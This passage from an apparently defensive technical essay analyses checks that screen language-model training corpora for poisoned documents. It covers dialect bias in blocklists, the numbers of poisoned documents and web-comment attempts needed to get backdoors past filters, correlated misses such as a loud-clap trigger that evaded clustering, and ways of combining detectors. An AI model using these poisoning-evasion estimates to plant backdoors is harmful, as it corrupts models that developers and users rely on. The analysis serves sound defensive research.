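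*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined the documents the blocklist had removed, using a program that estimates a document's dialect from its words. The blocklist had removed 42% of the documents the program labelled African American English and 32% of those it labelled Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those labelled White-aligned English. The paper also grouped a sample of 100,000 removed documents by vocabulary. Only 31% of the sample was in groups that were largely sexual. Other groups were about science, medicine, law or politics.

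The exact percentages are uncertain because the dialect labels are unreliable. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers to read C4 documents that the same program had labelled African American English. The readers found features of the dialect in only 23% to 45% of the documents, depending on the program's confidence in the label, and the share was lowest where confidence was highest. Many of the other documents were lists of search terms and musicians' names.

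Deas and colleagues also tested 16 newer filters for language, toxicity and quality on text from Common Crawl, and 13 of them favoured White Mainstream English over African American English. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as an example of good writing, which is surprising because Wikipedia contains little African American English. The researchers compared average scores, so their results show which dialect the filters favour but not how many documents a developer would lose.

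An overall removal rate can hide a large loss. Deas and colleagues counted 447,032 documents labelled African American English in C4 without the blocklist and 280,604 with it. More than a third disappeared, but a developer who looked only at the total would miss this because the removed documents made up only 0.04% of the corpus. A format can be lost in the same way. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, FineWeb's pipeline removed nearly all the real technical documentation. Clean data can also be lost when there is no poison to find, as Li and colleagues found when they tested TraceGuard.

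These losses are easy to measure because the base rate is low. When almost every document is clean, the share of documents that a check flags is almost exactly its false positive rate. The developer can calculate this share for each language, dialect, topic, website and file format without reading any documents. If a check flags 1% of the corpus but 40% of recipes, someone should read a few hundred of the flagged recipes. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* similarly recommends analysing false positives as closely as true positives.

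The developer could raise the threshold for recipes or exempt them, but either change would let more poisoned recipes through. Sending recipes to a different check takes more work but preserves more of the protection. For a dialect with little text in the corpus, I think the extra work is usually justified, because the developer can't easily replace what the filter removes.

### How many more documents an attacker needs

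When a developer deletes flagged documents, the remaining danger comes from the poisoned ones that the check misses. Suppose an attack works only if k poisoned documents reach the training data. A check with recall r lets through a fraction 1 − r, so on average the attacker has to plant

k / (1 − r)

documents. At 90% recall this is ten times as many as without the check, and at 99% it is a hundred times as many. The table shows the results for k = 250. Its last column applies to comments posted on random web pages, using the estimate by Graf and colleagues that 0.13% of such attempts end up in a corpus after ordinary filtering.

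| Recall of the added check | Poisoned documents that must reach the check | Attempts on random web pages |
|---|---|---|
| No added check | 250 | about 190,000 |
| 90% | 2,500 | about 1.9 million |
| 99% | 25,000 | about 19 million |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | about 190 million |

Small improvements in recall matter a great deal when recall is already high. Raising recall from 50% to 90% makes the attacker plant five times as many documents, and raising it from 90% to 99% makes the attacker plant ten times as many. By contrast, when the developer investigates flags, better recall hardly helps, and the result depends almost entirely on the false positive rate.

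A larger campaign is also easier to notice. Website owners may complain about the comments, spam filters may block the accounts, and an outlier test may flag the repeated claims. But the campaign would be less visible than the number of attempts suggests. Only about 3.4% of pages have a comment section, so 19 million attempts on random pages would produce at most about 650,000 comments, spread across the web.

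The value of k is also uncertain, because it depends on the planted behaviour and, for some poison, on the size of the corpus. A developer should therefore use the table to compare checks, not to decide how much poison is safe.

### Why a check tends to catch all of a poison or none

The formula gives only an average, which can mislead because copies of the same poison resemble each other. A check will catch nearly all of the copies if it detects a feature they all share, and miss nearly all of them otherwise.

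If a check with an average recall of 99% screens 250 planted documents, an average of 2.5 will survive. When each document has its own 1% chance of slipping through, more than ten will almost never survive. But if the check catches 99 out of 100 kinds of poison completely and misses the other kind completely, there is a 99% chance that no documents survive and a 1% chance that all 250 do. The developer has a realistic chance of ending up with a backdoored model only in the second case.

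Correlated misses also make the planting multiplier unreliable. If the check catches either every copy of a poison or none, planting extra copies doesn't help an attacker get past it.

An experiment on voice commands comes close to this all-or-nothing pattern. In *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense Against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification System*, Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues (2023) used a public collection of 85,511 one-second recordings in 12 classes, such as "left", "stop" and a class of miscellaneous words. They added a quiet clap to 5,407 miscellaneous recordings and relabelled them "left". A model trained on this data classified 99.75% of miscellaneous test recordings as "left" when they contained the clap.

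The defence first learns representations of the recordings without using their labels, then sorts the recordings into 1,000 clusters. It assumes that most labels in a cluster are correct and discards any recording whose label differs from the majority. It then uses the remaining recordings to improve the representations and repeats the process on the full dataset. Against the quiet clap, it removed 99.72% of the poison, and the attack's success rate fell to 0.25%.

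The researchers then changed details of the attack, such as the sound, its volume and the classes involved. In ten of the eleven versions, including the original, the filter removed at least 97.5% of the poison. In the other, which used a louder clap, it removed 0.02%, about one of more than 5,000 poisoned recordings, and the attack succeeded 99.51% of the time. Perhaps the louder clap made the poisoned recordings so similar that they formed clusters of their own, where "left" was the majority label.

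The filter almost completely stopped most of the eleven versions of the attack and did nothing against one. Its average recall was about 90%, but its recall was not close to that on any single version. A developer who entered 90% into the formula would wrongly conclude that an attacker needed ten times as much poison.

The study also shows that the number of poisoned samples left after filtering matters. Removing 99% of the poison would still leave 54 recordings. When the researchers removed poison at random until only a fixed number remained, a few dozen were enough to make the attack's success rate jump. Fifty-four is far below 250, but this dataset was tiny and the target behaviour was a single wrong label. Developers need experiments on a similar kind of model to determine how many surviving documents they can tolerate.

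### Why published error rates may not hold

Developers will usually find real numbers for these formulas in research papers. Precision is the least likely to carry over to another corpus, because it depends on the base rate. The assumed check, with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate, would have a precision of 92% on a benchmark in which 10% of documents are poisoned, but only 0.0025% in the web corpus.

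Recall and the false positive rate don't depend on the base rate, but they do depend on which documents are tested. In *Deep Ignorance*, for example, O'Brien and colleagues ran their blocklist on both a labelled test set and a full corpus. On two versions of the test set, its recall was about 98% and its precision was 58% and 44%. These figures imply that it flagged more than half of the harmless documents in one version and nearly 70% in the other. On the corpus, it flagged 8.42% of all documents, so its false positive rate there was at most about 8%.

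The test set was much harder because many of its harmless documents were biology papers, which use the same vocabulary as the material the researchers wanted to remove. A poison benchmark can just as easily be too easy, if its clean examples are tidier than real web pages. The recall figure can't account for ordinary web pages that the blocklist missed, because the only ones in the test set were pages the blocklist had already flagged.

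A detector can also learn to recognise where the examples came from. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) trained a detector on 10,000 harmless Android apps from Google's store and 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese app stores. It found 96.4% of the malicious apps. When they repeated the experiment with malicious apps from Google's store, it found only 84.6%. A second detector's rate fell from 88.3% to 73.4%. One of the strongest signs of a harmless app had been the web address of Google's store, which has nothing to do with whether an app is malicious. A poison detector could similarly learn to recognise patterns produced by the script that researchers used to write the poison.

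Arp and colleagues also reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences. In 90% of them, the data was at least partly unrepresentative of the real problem, and more than half relied at least partly on laboratory tests without properly discussing the practical limits. The papers covered subjects such as malware and network intrusion, so they are only indirect evidence about poison detectors. But poison detectors seem more likely to have these problems, because researchers have large collections of real malware, while they made almost all the poison in detection studies themselves.

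Detection methods also lose accuracy on new kinds of data. Thebaud and colleagues tested activation clustering and spectral signatures, two outlier tests that had worked against some attacks on images, on voice commands. Activation clustering removed 4% of the poisoned recordings and 24% of the clean ones. Spectral signatures removed 70% of the poisoned recordings and 43% of the clean ones, and the attack still succeeded 99.5% of the time.

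### How much testing would be enough

Even with perfectly representative data, very low error rates take an enormous number of examples to confirm. If a check's true false positive rate is f, the probability that it raises no false alarm on n clean documents is

(1 − f)ⁿ ≈ e^(−fn)

This probability is 5% when fn is about 3. If a check raises no false alarms on n documents, the developer can therefore be about 95% confident that its false positive rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Nelson and colleagues' check raised no false alarms on 120 ordinary spam emails, so by this rule their result was compatible with a false positive rate of 2.5%.

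A test with no false alarms on 50,000 clean documents would establish only that the false-alarm rate is below 0.006%, which still allows up to 60,000 false alarms in a corpus of a billion documents. About half the flags would be correct at a rate of 2.5 in 10 million. To confirm that the rate is below that level, the developer would need to test 12 million clean documents without a single false alarm. Checking by hand that those documents are clean would take 100 person-years at a minute each.

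A developer can estimate a check's false positive rate more easily by running it on a random sample of web pages, reading only the pages it flags, and treating the rest as clean. This works because poison is rare. If the corpus has 250 poisoned documents per billion, a sample of 12 million pages would contain only about three. But a check with a false positive rate of 1% would flag about 120,000 of those pages, so reading them all is practical only if the check already has a very low false positive rate. The reviewers must also be able to recognise poison, which is difficult if it is a fluent false claim.

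Recall is harder to measure because it requires known poison. By the rule of three, a check that catches all of 300 independent poisoned documents probably has a recall of at least 99%. But 300 copies of the same poison are not independent and provide little more evidence than one copy, so counting kinds of poison is more informative. Li and colleagues tested 19 attack configurations, an unusually large number. Even a check that caught all the poison in 19 randomly chosen attacks could miss about 15% of the kinds of attack that exist. Researchers mostly choose published attacks, so a check could miss a much higher share of new ones.

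### Combining checks

A developer can flag a document only if two checks both flag it, or if either one does. Requiring both lowers the false positive rate and recall, while accepting either raises them. If the two checks make unrelated mistakes and each has 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate, requiring both would catch about 98% of poisoned documents and wrongly flag about 100,000 of a billion clean ones. Accepting either would catch 99.99% of poisoned documents and wrongly flag about 20 million clean ones.

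| Rule | Recall | False positive rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 99% | 1% | 10 million |
| Both must flag | 98.01% | 0.01% | 100,000 |
| Either may flag | 99.99% | 1.99% | 19.9 million |

Requiring both checks to flag a document is suitable when people will investigate the flags, because about 1 flag in 400 would now be correct and one person could review them all in ten months. If flagged documents will be deleted instead, a flag from either check can be enough. This loses only another 1% of the data, and an attacker would have to plant 2.5 million documents for 250 to survive.

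Multiplying the rates for more checks in this way soon gives unbelievable results. For four such checks that all had to agree, the calculation predicts that they would flag about 240 poisoned documents and only 10 clean ones. It is valid only if the checks make mistakes independently. In practice, an outlier test, a perplexity filter and a quality classifier may all flag a clean page because it is in an obscure dialect, and may all miss a false claim because it is written fluently.

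The combined false positive rate of two checks is the first check's rate multiplied by the second check's rate on the clean documents that the first one flagged. If each check flags 1% of all clean documents, but the second flags 30% of those the first wrongly flagged, the combined rate is 0.3%. In a corpus of about a billion documents, that produces 3 million false alarms instead of the 100,000 expected if the checks' errors were independent, and only about 1 flag in 12,000 is correct.

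If the first check misses 1% of the poison and the second catches only half of what remains, the two together miss 0.5%. An attacker would then have to plant 50,000 documents to get 250 through, compared with 2.5 million if each check missed 1% independently.

The two-stage filter in *Deep Ignorance* shows how much checks can overlap in practice. For part of the training data, a small language model reviewed the documents that the blocklist had flagged and approved those it considered harmless, which reduced the share of documents removed from 9.36% to 4.96%. The model therefore agreed with 53% of the blocklist's flags, partly because O'Brien and colleagues set it to remove doubtful documents. They estimated that building the filter and applying both stages to all the training data would take less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. The blocklist needs very little computation,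 and the language model reads only the documents that the blocklist flags.

Multiplying the rates from successive stages is valid when each rate is measured on the documents that reached that stage. Graf and colleagues calculated their 0.13% this way, so correlated errors among the filters they tested don't invalidate it.

The estimate of 19 million attempts for an added check with 99% recall is less certain, because it assumes that the check would catch 99% of the poisoned comments that survive the ordinary filters. If researchers measured its recall on unfiltered comments, many of the comments it caught might have been crude ones that those filters would have removed anyway. If the check caught only 80% of the comments that survive, an attacker would need fewer than a million attempts.
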